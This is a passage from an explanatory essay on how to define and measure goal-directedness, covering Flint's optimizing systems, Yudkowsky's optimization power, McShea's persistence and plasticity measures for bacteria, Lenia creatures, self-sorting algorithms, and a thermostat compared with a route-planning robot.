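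The first three steps work, though if the attractor is a set of states, different starts may end in different members of it. The step to negative feedback is weaker. A thirsty dog behind a fence may have to run away from its bowl to reach the gate, so its distance from the bowl grows before it shrinks. If reaching the bowl is an attractor, that guarantees only that the distance closes eventually. A device that reduced the distance at every moment would get stuck at the fence, like James's iron filings against the card.

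Heylighen also lists concerted action, in which many parts work together towards one result. A system can have an attractor without concerted action. Two marbles in two separate bowls form a system whose attractor is both marbles at the bottom, but neither marble affects the other.

A system is far from equilibrium if it depends on a steady supply of energy or matter, as a tree depends on light and water. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Heylighen requires this because we would not intuitively call a marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl goal-directed. The marble has an attractor and a basin, so it has equifinality, plasticity and persistence without any flow of energy. Heylighen therefore added the requirement to exclude the marble, as Nagel did with orthogonality, and did not derive it from the attractor.

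It does this better than orthogonality did, and it lets in most of the machines Nagel cared about. CLEA's *A RESEARCH STORY*, which describes a project on the origins of goal-directedness, includes thermostats along with hearts and the white blood cells that chase invaders. But *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* objects that the requirement excludes Lenia, a computer simulation whose patterns satisfy many of the criteria, because nothing in Lenia corresponds to energy. Counting the electricity used by the computer running Lenia would let Lenia in, but it would also let in a simulated marble in a bowl.

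Barandiaran and Rama also treat goals as attractors, but as transient ones. These fit an animal better than fixed ones, since the bowl attracts the dog only until the dog has drunk.

### How improbable the outcome is

Flint compares his approach with Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, which measures optimization from the outcome. Yudkowsky asks how highly an agent ranks the outcome, and how unlikely one at least that good would be to arise by itself. If only one arrangement in 1,024 is at least that good, the process has achieved $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of optimization.

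Suppose ten coins lie on a table, all showing heads, and somebody wants them that way. Only one of the $2^{10} = 1024$ arrangements is that good, so the coins score 10 bits. They score the same whether a child turned them over one at a time or someone threw them down and they all happened to land heads. Flint's definition depends on what happens next. If a passer-by turns one coin to tails, the child and the coins are an optimizing system if the child turns it back, but the coins alone are not if nobody does.

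The two approaches suit different evidence. An archaeologist who finds a stone axe can ask how likely the stone was to take that shape naturally, but cannot disturb a toolmaker who died long ago. Flint's test is better at excluding luck. It also does not require anyone to identify the agent or its preferences beforehand, which is the requirement Flint mainly wanted to avoid. However, his target set is all or nothing, so it cannot rank one failure above another as a preference order can.

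### Redundant words, single steps and goals without an end

A reviewer of the essay argued that the clause about perturbations adds nothing. If every state in the basin leads to the target set, a system pushed to another state in the basin will still get there. Removing the clause leaves the mathematical definition of an attractor, which Flint acknowledges is very close to his concept.

The reviewer is right if the state space includes everything that the perturbation changes. But if an observer describes the square-root program by its estimate alone, a change to the step size is not a move from one state to another. The word "attractor" then leaves open whether the program should survive that change, a question the clause at least raises.

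Perturbations also make strict attractors hard to find. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) notes that outside events can always push a real system out of one. It replaces the strict attractor with a degree of attractiveness that combines the basin's width, which makes it easy to enter, with its depth, which makes it hard to leave.

Even a system in a deep basin may not arrive if the disturbances keep coming. If somebody overwrote the estimate with 2 after every step, the square-root program would calculate 1.2 each time and never get closer. It would still tend towards the right answer, but nobody could tell this from its results.

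A more serious objection is that some programs find the answer in one step. To minimise $x^2-6x+10$, a program can work out that the slope is $2x-6$, set this to zero and output 3. It doesn't gradually improve an estimate. If a fault changes the 6 in the slope to an 8, the program outputs 4, and nothing corrects it. The commenter who raised this objection said that Flint's definition depends on time passing, but the problem of finding a minimum doesn't involve time. Flint called it a fascinating case but did not at first see why depending on time was a flaw.

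Sommerhoff's scheme handles this program easily. Like the hunter, the program fits its response to the circumstances and cannot correct it afterwards. The formula a user types in is the coenetic variable, and the answer varies with it to match the minimum each time. The program is therefore plastic over a wide range of problems but not persistent. As with the frog's strike at a fly, whether it should count as goal-directed depends on whether goal-directedness requires correction along the way. Flint's definition requires it, but Sommerhoff's does not.

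Some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever their speed, and Flint himself noticed that a person who wants money has no final bank balance in mind. Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a preference ordering over states and looking for a robust tendency to move toward states ranked higher.

Flint worried that every system would then pass, because an observer can always invent an order that fits whatever happened. A commenter answered with a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so only an order that ranks every state equally seems to fit, and that order should not count. Flint conceded the example and came to think a version with preferences was possible if someone could measure how tightly the order constrains the system. An order with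 no preferences would have to score zero, and moving at random up a very gentle slope should score hardly anything.

### Entropy and closed systems

Flint asks for a physically closed system and describes it by the arrangement of its atoms, which together create a problem. The basic laws of mechanics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never turn into the same exact state. If the basin contains a million exact states, they will become a million different exact states at any later time, and the target set can hold them all only if it contains at least a million states. A completely described closed system therefore can't move from a larger basin into a smaller target set.

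A commenter made the same point with a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil and air. Growth releases heat, so there are far more ways to arrange the atoms as a mushroom and warm air than as the original spores and food, even though the finished mushroom looks like a special arrangement of matter.

Flint had discussed a different problem with entropy, which is that any sealed box eventually runs out of power and everything in it decays into a uniform gas, so no system tends towards its target set forever. He suggested either assuming an external power supply or considering only what happens up to some deadline. The power supply also helps with the mushroom objection, because the system is then no longer closed and can get rid of its heat, but the deadline doesn't, because the number of exact states is the same at every moment.

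The other way out is to describe the system in less detail. The square-root computer reaches the same final estimate from many first estimates, even though its atoms, and those of the air it has warmed, end up in a different exact state each time. The level of detail also changes how we classify a metal bar that starts out hot at one end. If we describe the bar by the temperatures along it, it is a strong optimizing system, because its final state, with all the temperatures equal, looks very special. But the atoms have far more possible arrangements in the even bar than in the uneven one. Flint is counting such arrangements when he says that the universe, as it runs down towards disorder, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

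### Ten bits or twenty

If the observer has to choose which variables to describe, the choice affects any measure that counts states. Suppose that someone divides the marble's bowl into 1,024 small cells. The marble can start in any of them and always ends in the lowest. The narrowing is

$$\log_2 \frac{1024}{1} = 10 \text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose the room has ten lamps, each on or off, and a timer switches them all off in the evening. An observer who includes the lamps has $1024 \times 2^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ starting states and still only one final state, so the narrowing is 20 bits. Robustness also increases, because the system now corrects disturbances to ten more things. With enough lamps, the system could score higher than a tree, even though the marble rolls exactly as before.

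One solution is to include every state with the marble in the lowest cell in the target set, whatever the condition of the lamps. There are then 1,024 acceptable final states, and $\log_2(1{,}048{,}576/1024)$ is 10 bits again. Yudkowsky's measure does this automatically if the preferences concern only the marble. But Flint wanted to do without preferences, and the system's behaviour gives no reason to ignore the lamps, since they all end up off.

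The commenter who raised the problem of dummy variables suggested using the simplest adequate description of the system, which would remove the lamps. He doubted that this fully solved the problem, because two observers can disagree about which description is simplest.

Comparing two systems that share a state space is safer than relying on a single score. If the marble lies on a flat table divided into 1,024 cells, it stays in whichever cell it starts in, and the narrowing is zero. Counting the lamps raises the narrowing to 10 bits. The bowl's narrowing is 10 bits greater than the table's whether or not we count the lamps, so the comparison is fair. A marble and a tree have no natural state space in common, so they cannot be compared this way.

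### Whether the observer creates the goal

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same facts. She argues that a system pursues a goal when many initial states lead to few final ones, so its entropy falls. But in a complete description of the world, the initial state can always be recovered from later ones. The observer therefore has to leave something out, and Samengo thinks this omission creates the goal.

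Her main example is a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A demon controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left, until they are all on the left. If there are ten molecules, each of which could have started on either side, 1,024 possible arrangements have become one. Someone who watches only the gas could say that it wants to shrink, and would predict its behaviour well. But the demon needed to know where each molecule was, and its memory now holds the ten bits that the gas has lost. If the observer counts the memory as part of the system, the number of possible states has not fallen.

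The one-way bottle cap is a Maxwell's demon, so it would need a memory or a supply of energy to work. Samengo points out that in ordinary life, too, we choose what to count as part of a system. She says plants grow because we call the part that grows each spring the plant and exclude the dirt left on the ground each autumn. Flint's tree reaches its target set partly because he ignores what happens to its fallen leaves.

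Samengo also says that any system whose entropy falls can be given a goal. That is far too broad as a definition, since a cup of coffee loses entropy as it cools. She accepts that people ascribe goals more selectively. They do it when the source of order is hidden or too laborious to describe, and when the ascription improves their predictions. If the demon worked only on some days, "the gas wants to shrink" would predict the gas's behavior less accurately, and an observer would need a better account.

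Observers choose which variables count, but it does not follow that they create goals. Once the variables are chosen, it is a matter of fact whether the gas gathers on the left and whether it does so again after a disturbance. A train's speed similarly depends on the chosen reference frame. It is zero relative to a passenger and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but the passenger does not create the train's motion. Samengo has good grounds for saying that no goal appears in a complete description of every particle, but temperature does not appear in one either, and it can still be measured.

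### Later work on the definition

Researchers who followed Flint have mostly kept the basin and tried to make the rest of the definition more precise. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, says there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The group is willing to count all attractors as optimizers, including marbles, but considers agents the more interesting kind. An observer could also call any outcome the target. The group does not think this seriously threatens such definitions, but it expects a good one to clarify the matter.

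The states of an ergodic system eventually spread over the whole state space, so the system cannot stay in a small target set forever. The group therefore concludes that optimization may be a temporary property of a system's path. This is close to Flint's idea of a deadline, and it fits the tree, which reaches its full size and later dies.

Alex Altair, who works with Dovetail, says the most useful thing he took from Flint was starting with a whole system and its possible states. Many other definitions depend on what would have happened without the optimizer, which is misleading when something else would have produced the same result. If a second cook would have made the same soup, removing the first wouldn't change dinner, even though the first cook made it. In Flint's framework, we only need to spill some of the soup and see whether she makes more.

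The reviewer who found the perturbation clause redundant thinks the framework's omission of learning is more important. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards a result without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this condition, pandemics and runaway global warming count as optimizing systems. Flint would accept these cases, because he never claimed that every optimizing system is an agent, but he does not say exactly what an optimizing system needs to be an agent.

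Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) asks whether behaviour could settle this after all. If a system reaches its targets in a wide enough range of environments, perhaps it must contain something like a model of the world and a procedure for choosing actions. A list of ready-made responses could produce the same behaviour over any limited range, but it would have to grow with every new situation and would eventually become too large to fit inside the system.

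## Bacteria, simulated creatures and sorting programs as measured cases

Some researchers have tried to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that they can film or simulate. One of these is the bacterium *Escherichia coli* moving towards food. It swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It swims for longer before tumbling if the concentration of food is rising, so on average it drifts towards the food without steering.

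### What guides the bacterium

In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) attributes this behaviour to the chemical gradient around the bacterium. He calls the gradient a field, meaning a physical structure that is larger than the thing it guides and stable for long enough to guide it. Because the gradient covers a wide area, it can direct the bacterium from wherever it starts, which makes the bacterium plastic, and from wherever a current leaves it, which makes it persistent. McShea says the Earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle back to its home beach in the same way.

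The field does not determine the bacterium's exact path. Babcock and McShea (2023) point out in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that the gradient affects only how long the bacterium swims before it tumbles. Mechanisms inside the cell produce the tumbles, and each new direction is random. They compare this to a helium balloon drifting around a room. The balloon determines the average position of its atoms, but each atom can move anywhere inside it.

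Babcock and McShea also claim that guidance always comes from outside, because nothing inside the bacterium contains information about where the food is. This is only half right, since the target depends on the cell as well as the gradient. The gradient determines where the concentration is higher, but not whether the bacterium goes there. A mutant that swam for longer when the concentration fell would move away from the food in the same gradient.

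McShea claims that virtually all goal-directed systems have the structure that field theory describes, because the alternatives are too fragile. He does not offer this as a definition. A car could in principle reach its destination by following a fixed list of turns, without any outside signal, but the slightest error would ruin the journey.

McShea's theory applies to a wide range of cases. The white-throated rail, a bird, colonised the island of Aldabra and lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the same species colonised it and lost flight again. McShea treats the island's ecology as a field that guided both lineages. He also accepts that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some degree, so the theory needs a way to measure degrees of goal-directedness.

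### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose a formula for each property. Persistence is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R},$$

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that end nearer the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so if the moves were random. On a line without walls, *R* is one half. An animal that makes 60 of its 100 moves towards the goal then has a persistence of 0.2. If it always moved towards the goal, it would score 1, and if it moved at random, it would score about 0.

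Walls change *R* by limiting the possible moves. At one point on the edge of Lee and McShea's grid, only one of the three possible moves leads nearer the goal, so *R* is one third. In the corner opposite the goal, every possible move leads nearer, so moving nearer is no evidence of persistence, and the formula is undefined.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and fit a straight line. If *S* is the slope of the line, plasticity is

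$$Q = \frac{1}{S}.$$

Something that always goes straight to the goal scores 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, the score is 0.5.

These formulas change what the words mean. Nagel asked whether a system could reach its goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea ask how directly it gets there, because even a random walker will eventually reach any point on an unbounded line or grid. Their persistence formula also leaves out perturbations. They reason that only a thing's movement from its present position matters, however it got there. This reasoning works for a push but not for a shut door, which changes the route the system has to take.

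### A bacterium, a person and a marble

Lee and McShea applied the formulas to films of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. They divided the channel into bands and checked the bacteria's positions every half second. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045. To measure plasticity, they chose an arbitrary line across the channel as the goal. One line gave 0.71 and another gave 0.50.

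They also hid a heat source under a metal plate marked with a grid and asked one person to find it by moving a finger along the grid lines. He did this 40 times, with the source in a new place each time. On average, he first felt the heat about four units from the source. Within that distance, his persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. His persistence was usually lower further away, but still above zero, partly because he avoided the edges and explored new parts of the plate. His plasticity was 0.18.

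The grid lowers the plasticity score. If the source is three units across and four up, it is five units away in a straight line, but the finger has to make seven moves. Even a perfect searcher would score only 5/7, or about 0.71, in this case.

Lee and McShea don't rank the bacterium against the person, because the two tasks are too different. But they conclude from the results that goal-directedness comes in degrees. They also conclude that it has at least two partly independent dimensions, because the bacterium had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse.

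The conclusion that goal-directedness comes in degrees is plausible, but the measurements add little support to it, because a formula that can give any value up to 1 will give intermediate values for almost anything that moves. Lee and McShea accept that researchers may one day find a threshold above which a system is goal-directed, though they do not propose one.

Persistence and plasticity can differ in principle. Lee and McShea imagine someone who zigzags so finely that nearly every step brings him closer to the goal, but only slightly. He is persistent but not plastic. Someone who mostly wandered at random but occasionally made a long dash straight for the goal would be plastic but not persistent.

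However, the bacterium is weak evidence for this. Suppose something moves along a line in equal steps with a constant persistence of *P*. It gets nearer the goal by *P* steps per move on average, so from a distance *d* its average path length is

$$\frac{d}{P}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad S = \frac{1}{P} \quad\text{and}\quad Q = P.$$

The two measures are then equal, so a walker with a persistence of 0.04 would also have a plasticity of 0.04, not 0.71. We should expect some difference, because real bacteria do not take equal steps and Lee and McShea used median path lengths rather than averages. But they also counted only the bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, which probably favoured those that happened to be swimming straight at it. Lee and McShea acknowledge the selection but doubt that it biased the slope. Bacteria in a channel without a gradient would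 be a good test, but they report no such comparison.

Lee and McShea chose the target in both experiments. The person had agreed to look for the heat, so it was his target too, but the line across the channel made no difference to the bacteria, which could swim straight past it.

A marble can score higher than either of them in Lee and McShea's basic model, where a run ends as soon as the moving object reaches the goal. A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls straight to the bottom, so it scores 1 on both measures.

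The result is very different if the observer keeps counting until the marble stops. Suppose each turning point is a fifth nearer the bottom than the last. The marble then travels nine times its starting distance from the bottom, so its plasticity is 0.11. Friction makes each outward movement slightly shorter in time than the inward movement before it, so the marble moves inwards about 52 per cent of the time and has a persistence of about 0.045, the same as the bacterium's.

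| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | About 0.04 in most bands | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the line |
| Person who can feel the heat | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.18 over whole runs |
| Marble, until it first reaches the bottom | 1 | 1 |
| Marble, until it stops | About 0.045 | 0.11 |

These measures therefore do not solve the equilibrium problem, and Lee and McShea do not claim that they do. The measures are most useful for comparing similar systems under the same conditions, such as two strains of bacteria in one channel.

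### Simulated creatures that turn away

Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, which rises or falls depending on a weighted average of the values of the cells around it. Lenia is called continuous because a cell can have any value in this range, whereas cells in simpler automata are either on or off. Under some rules, a patch of active cells keeps its shape and glides across the grid like a small animal.

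*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (May 2026) tested four of these patterns, which it calls creatures, with one kind of perturbation, a blank region that gives no information to the cells around it. A cell near a blank region averages only the cells that remain visible. The study arranged blank regions in ten environments and started each creature in the middle of each one, facing each of 360 directions in turn. It measured how much of a 2,000-step run the creature survived.

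Three of the creatures tended to turn away from the blank regions, although nothing in Lenia's rule mentions avoidance. The researchers named this behaviour agnosiophobia, meaning fear of the unknown. O2u survived longest on average. It began to turn before its body reached a blank region, because its outer cells were already averaging over part of that region. The fourth creature, S1s, usually died when it met a blank region.

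To find out why, the researchers placed a small permanent blank patch at each active cell of each creature in turn. They measured how long the creature took to recover its shape, how distorted it became and how far its heading changed. The creature generally turned away from the side with the patch. Large turns happened only after long recoveries with a lot of distortion, and the places that caused them were next to places where a patch was fatal. In S1s, a patch on most of the front was fatal, so the creature usually died before it could turn.

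The researchers call this partial equifinality. The creature returns to the same shape after different disturbances, but its new heading depends on the disturbance. Its target set therefore includes its shape at every position and heading. This explains how a creature can turn without losing its shape, but not why it turns away from danger. A creature that recovered its shape by turning towards the blank region would be just as equifinal until it died. The researchers acknowledge that the creature could have turned in a different direction.

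The researchers chose shape as the target, but they based the standard for recovery on the creatures themselves. They took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature and counted it as recovered from a disturbance when it returned to the range of variation in those snapshots. This is less arbitrary than a line across a channel. But the comparison uses only a sorted list of the cells' values, so it ignores where the cells are. By the same method, a photograph would match a copy with all its pixels shuffled. The researchers say the comparison still reliably distinguishes an intact creature from one that has died, spread uncontrollably or turned into something else.

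A marble would also do very well on the recovery test, and it can be partially equifinal. If someone flicks a marble diagonally in a long, level gutter, it returns to the lowest line but stops further along. The Lenia creature differs from the marble because its turn comes from the way its own cells restore its shape, not from a push by the blank region.

The researchers use these results to challenge Heylighen's restriction of goal-directedness to systems far from equilibrium. They argue that, besides Lenia, this restriction could exclude any system whose energy use is unusual or hard to identify, however rich its behaviour. They suggest instead ranking systems by features of their attractors and basins, which would put the ball in a bowl on the same scale as the creatures. They leave open whether basins alone could provide a general measure.

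This is a good reason to doubt that energy is what matters, but it will not persuade someone who wants to exclude the marble. If persistence and plasticity are why we say a Lenia creature has a goal, they are also a reason to say a marble has one. The researchers can accept this because their scale includes both.

### Sorting programs with broken parts

The biologist Michael Levin, who worked on the Lenia study, had earlier looked for similar abilities in even simpler programs. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, adapted three standard methods for sorting numbers. Normally, one program moves all the numbers, but in their version each number is a "cell" that follows its own rule. In bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In selection sort, a cell can swap with a distant cell that occupies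 its target position. Insertion sort resembles bubble sort, but a cell can move only to the left, and only once the cells to its left are in order.

Zhang and colleagues then broke up to three cells in arrays of 100. Some broken cells could not start a swap but could still be moved by other cells, while some could not move at all. The researchers counted an error wherever a cell was smaller than the one to its left. The table gives the average number of errors over 100 runs.

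| Broken cells | Bubble sort, movable | Selection sort, movable | Bubble sort, fixed | Selection sort, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Bubble sort tolerates movable broken cells better, and selection sort tolerates fixed ones better, so neither is more robust in general. In every version, the self-moving cells made fewer errors than the conventional programs.

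The error count can be low even when the list is badly sorted. In bubble sort, no other cell can cross a fixed cell. If the fixed cell is in the middle, the cells on each side sort themselves, but about half of the numbers are on the wrong side. The count is still at most two, because the order is wrong only next to the fixed cell. In selection sort, cells can swap across the fixed cell, so it is likely to be the only one out of place. The errors of 1.91 and 1.00 in the first row therefore represent very different amounts of disorder.

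Zhang and colleagues also report what they call delayed gratification, moving further from a goal temporarily in order to get closer later. They measure progress by sortedness, the percentage of cells that are larger than the one to their left, with the first cell always counting as correct. If sortedness falls and then rises, the score is

$$D = \frac{\text{rise} - \text{fall}}{\text{fall}}.$$

A fall of 10 points followed by a rise of 12 scores 0.2. The average score rose from 0.24 with no broken cells to 0.37 with three for bubble sort, and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort do not backtrack at random, because they backtrack more when there are obstacles. The researchers compare this to William James's contrast between Romeo and the magnet.

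A small example suggests a different interpretation. Here, bubble sort puts four numbers in order, with no broken cells.

| Order | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 75% | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls at the first swap, but every swap reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order, counting pairs that are not neighbours. This is always true of bubble and insertion sort, because they only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order. Broken cells can prevent swaps but cannot make a swap increase this number, so by this measure the programs never move away from the goal.

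One could say the same of the dog that runs away from its bowl to reach a gate, since its walking distance to the bowl keeps falling. But the dog has to ignore the smell of the water coming through the fence. The sorting program has no rule that responds to sortedness, so its cells do not pass up an immediate gain to get a later one.

A marble can also score highly for delayed gratification. Suppose it starts at a height of 5 centimetres on a track, rolls into a dip at 2 centimetres, crosses a hump at 3 centimetres and reaches the bottom at 0. If height measures its distance from the goal, the marble loses 1 centimetre of progress on the hump and then gains 3. Its score is 2, higher than any of the averages for bubble or insertion sort.

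Each cell in Zhang and colleagues' study keeps comparing itself with its neighbours, so it would start swapping again if someone moved it to the wrong place. This local correction is better evidence of persistence than the falls in sortedness are. Zhang and colleagues say that the cells receive no feedback, because no step checks whether a swap has worked, but that claim is too strong given these repeated comparisons.

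The researchers chose increasing order as the target, but they also mixed cells that sorted in opposite directions. These arrays started at about 50 per cent sortedness and settled at roughly 43, 74 or 38 per cent, depending on the mixture. No cell's rule specified these values. If settling at a stable value were enough for having a goal, each mixed array would have a goal that none of its cells had.

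When cells used different methods to sort in the same direction, those with the same method tended to cluster together during the sort, although no rule mentioned the methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour can aim for a particular degree of clustering. But the clusters disappeared by the end when every number was different. They sometimes remained when numbers could repeat, but the researchers report no test of whether broken-up clusters would re-form. They also consider a more ordinary explanation, that cells using a faster method reach their places first.

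Brett Hall has criticised the clustering claim on the podcast TokCast. According to vladiim's forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, Hall objects that cells acting on their own are no longer the original algorithms, and that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair criticism of the claim to have found something new in familiar programs, but it does not affect the falls in sortedness, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the conventional versions. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, an independent web page, recreates some of the experiments as animations. These can help a reader check how the rules work, but confirming the reported averages would require many repeated runs.

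## A thermostat and a route planner compared

A thermostat responds only to the present temperature, while a route-planning robot works out a path before it moves. Both are persistent and plastic, so they fall in the same class if the criteria are treated as yes-or-no tests. Disturbing both machines in the same ways shows where they differ.

### The two machines

The thermostat controls a heat pump, which can either warm a room or cool it. For simplicity, suppose that it sends a heating signal whenever the room is below 20 degrees and a cooling signal whenever the room is above. It is 5 degrees outside, and the room loses heat in proportion to the difference. While the pump is heating, the temperature *T* changes, in degrees an hour, at the rate

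$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 5 - \frac{T-5}{5}.$$

If the pump never stopped heating, the room would settle at 30 degrees.

The robot has to cross a floor of square tiles to reach a charging dock behind a wall with two doors. It has a map, and it can sense its own position and whether a door beside it is shut. To plan a route, it numbers the dock 0, the open tiles next to the dock 1, the open tiles next to those 2, and so on. It then moves to the neighbouring tile with the lowest number, and recalculates after every move.

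The table is a plan of the floor. Where a tile has two numbers, the second applies after somebody shuts the upper door.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, then 7 | 2, then 6 | Door: 1, then shut | Dock: 0 |
| **2** | 4, then 6 | 3, then 5 | Wall | 1 |
| **3** | 5 | 4 | Door: 3 | 2 |

A robot at B1 is two moves from the dock. When the upper door shuts, the numbers in column B change from 2, 3, 4 to 6, 5, 4. The lowest number is now at the other end, so the robot goes down the column, through the lower door and up to the dock.

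The numbers work like heights in a bowl, and the robot always moves to a lower one. When an obstacle appears, the robot recalculates the numbers, whereas a marble's bowl keeps its shape.

### Disturbing both machines

| Disturbance | Thermostat | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Small displacement | Survives: a room at 18 degrees is back at 20 in 55 minutes | Survives: after a push from B1 to B2, it needs three moves instead of two |
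| Large displacement | Survives: a room at 10 degrees is back at 20 in about three and a half hours | Survives: if somebody carries it to A3, it needs five moves |
| Blocked path | Fails: if furniture holds back half of the heat, the room never gets above 17.5 degrees | Survives: with the upper door shut, it needs six moves from B1 |
| Reversed actuator | Fails: the pump cools a cold room | Fails: it drives away from the dock |
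| Disconnected actuator | Fails: the room cools to 5 degrees | Fails: it stays where it is |
| Having to move away first | Fails: the pump ices up | Survives: it goes from 2 tiles away to 2.8 before it gets any closer |

In cold, damp weather, ice collects on a heat pump's outdoor coil and gradually stops the pump from working. Running the pump backwards for a few minutes melts the ice, but this takes heat out of the house. While the room is cold, the thermostat sends only the heating signal, so it never starts the defrosting.

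The robot can handle two disturbances that the thermostat can't: a blocked path and having to move away from its goal before reaching it. But passing those two tests doesn't prove that a system is planning. Heat pumps, for example, have a separate defrosting control that uses a timer or a sensor to run the pump backwards. This cools the house temporarily so that it can get warmer later, but nothing in the house has calculated that this will help.

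The robot recovers from displacements because it keeps measuring where it is, just as the thermostat keeps measuring the temperature. Planning does not explain this persistence. Suppose the robot planned once, at B1, and then followed the plan ("right, right") without checking its position again. If somebody moved it to A3 before it set off, it would end up in the lower doorway. Planning adds the ability to take a detour.

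The thermostat and the route planner differ in which disturbances they can overcome, but not in whether they have persistence, plasticity and equifinality.

### A ball, a barrier and a robot

Flint thinks this difference is one of degree. He starts with a ball in a valley, which behaves like the marble in the bowl. A barrier across the slope stops the ball. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the valley withstands more kinds of disturbance with the robot than without it. He concludes that there is a continuous gradient of robustness, with no point at which optimization begins.

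Other systems could fall between the ball and the robot. If the ground shook, the ball would bounce over low barriers but not high ones. A machine that pushed the ball in random directions would eventually get it past any barrier with a gap. Neither system plans, but both can overcome some of the obstacles that the robot can.

Adding a robot to carry the ball to the lowest point makes the system better at surviving barriers but, as Flint points out, more vulnerable to computer faults. One wrong bit could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead, whereas a ball by itself has no memory to corrupt. The gradient is therefore not a single scale, and calling one system more robust overall requires deciding how to weigh barriers against computer faults.

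The argument for a difference in kind is that robustness is only a symptom of goal-directedness. On this view, a route planner does something that a thermostat does not do at all, and the right test should detect it. Several candidates have been proposed for what this is.

### Prediction and temporal depth

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided feedback into predictive and non-predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target. A thermostat that responds only to the present temperature uses non-predictive feedback.

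This test does not separate thermostats from planners very well. Many old wall thermostats contain a small resistor that warms the sensor while the heating is on, so the heating stops slightly early and the room does not overshoot the set temperature. The resistor has the same effect as a forecast. The robot has no target path to extrapolate, because its dock doesn't move, but it does have to anticipate the result of its own movements.

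In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) base their distinction on that kind of anticipation. They use the free energy principle, which describes living things as reducing the mismatch between what their internal models predict and what they sense. Some systems reduce only the present mismatch, while others have models with temporal depth, which cover the future consequences of possible actions, including actions the system never takes.

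Beni and Friston use the example of a cup of tea. It cools at a rate that depends only on how much warmer it is than the room, so we can explain its cooling without supposing that the cup expects anything. A person who adds cold milk does so because she expects the tea to burn her otherwise. She may take a small sip first to find out how hot it is. Beni and Friston describe her as weighing the expected cost of an action against the information she expects to gain from it. They accept that the cup is goal-directed in a basic sense but reserve agency for systems like the tea drinker. By their distinction, the thermostat is nearer to the cup because it works by negative feedback.

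They also express the distinction in terms of Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present one. They say that the cooling of the tea is Markovian and an agent's behaviour is not. This version is less convincing, because it depends on what the observer includes in the state. If the robot's state includes its map and plan as well as its position, its next state also depends only on its present one. The useful part of the proposal is the claim that the model covers actions the system might take but doesn't.

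Temporal depth can be measured in the robot. Suppose it could look only a fixed number of moves ahead, and always headed for the tile within that range that was nearest to the dock in a straight line. At B1, with the upper door shut, it is two tiles from the dock. No tile within four moves is nearer, so a robot that looks four moves ahead stays at the door. D2 is five moves from B1 and one tile from the dock, so a robot that looks five moves ahead sets off round the wall.

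This helps to explain why both views seem right. How far a system looks ahead is a matter of degree, but a given wall stops every robot that looks ahead less than a certain distance and none that look further. An observer who tests robots with only one wall will therefore see two kinds, those that get past it and those that don't.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists use a devaluation experiment to apply Dickinson's distinction between goal-directed action and habit. They train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the rat ill after it eats the pellets. Finally, they return it to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and count how often it presses.

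The final stage delivers no pellets, so the rat cannot learn from fresh experience that pressing now has a bad result. If it presses less, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets make it ill. Rats with moderate training usually press less, whereas rats with much longer training often keep pressing as before.

The same test can distinguish two robots that look equally persistent. Suppose the left corridor leads to a socket that gives 10 units of charge, and the right corridor to one that gives 6. One robot has learned by trial and error to score the left turn 10 and the right turn 6. The other stores where each corridor leads and, separately, how much charge each socket gives. A technician then records in both robots' memories that the left socket is dead. The robot with separate records turns right at once. The robot with scores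 has nothing connecting the dead socket to the left turn, so it keeps going left until enough wasted journeys have lowered that turn's score below 6.

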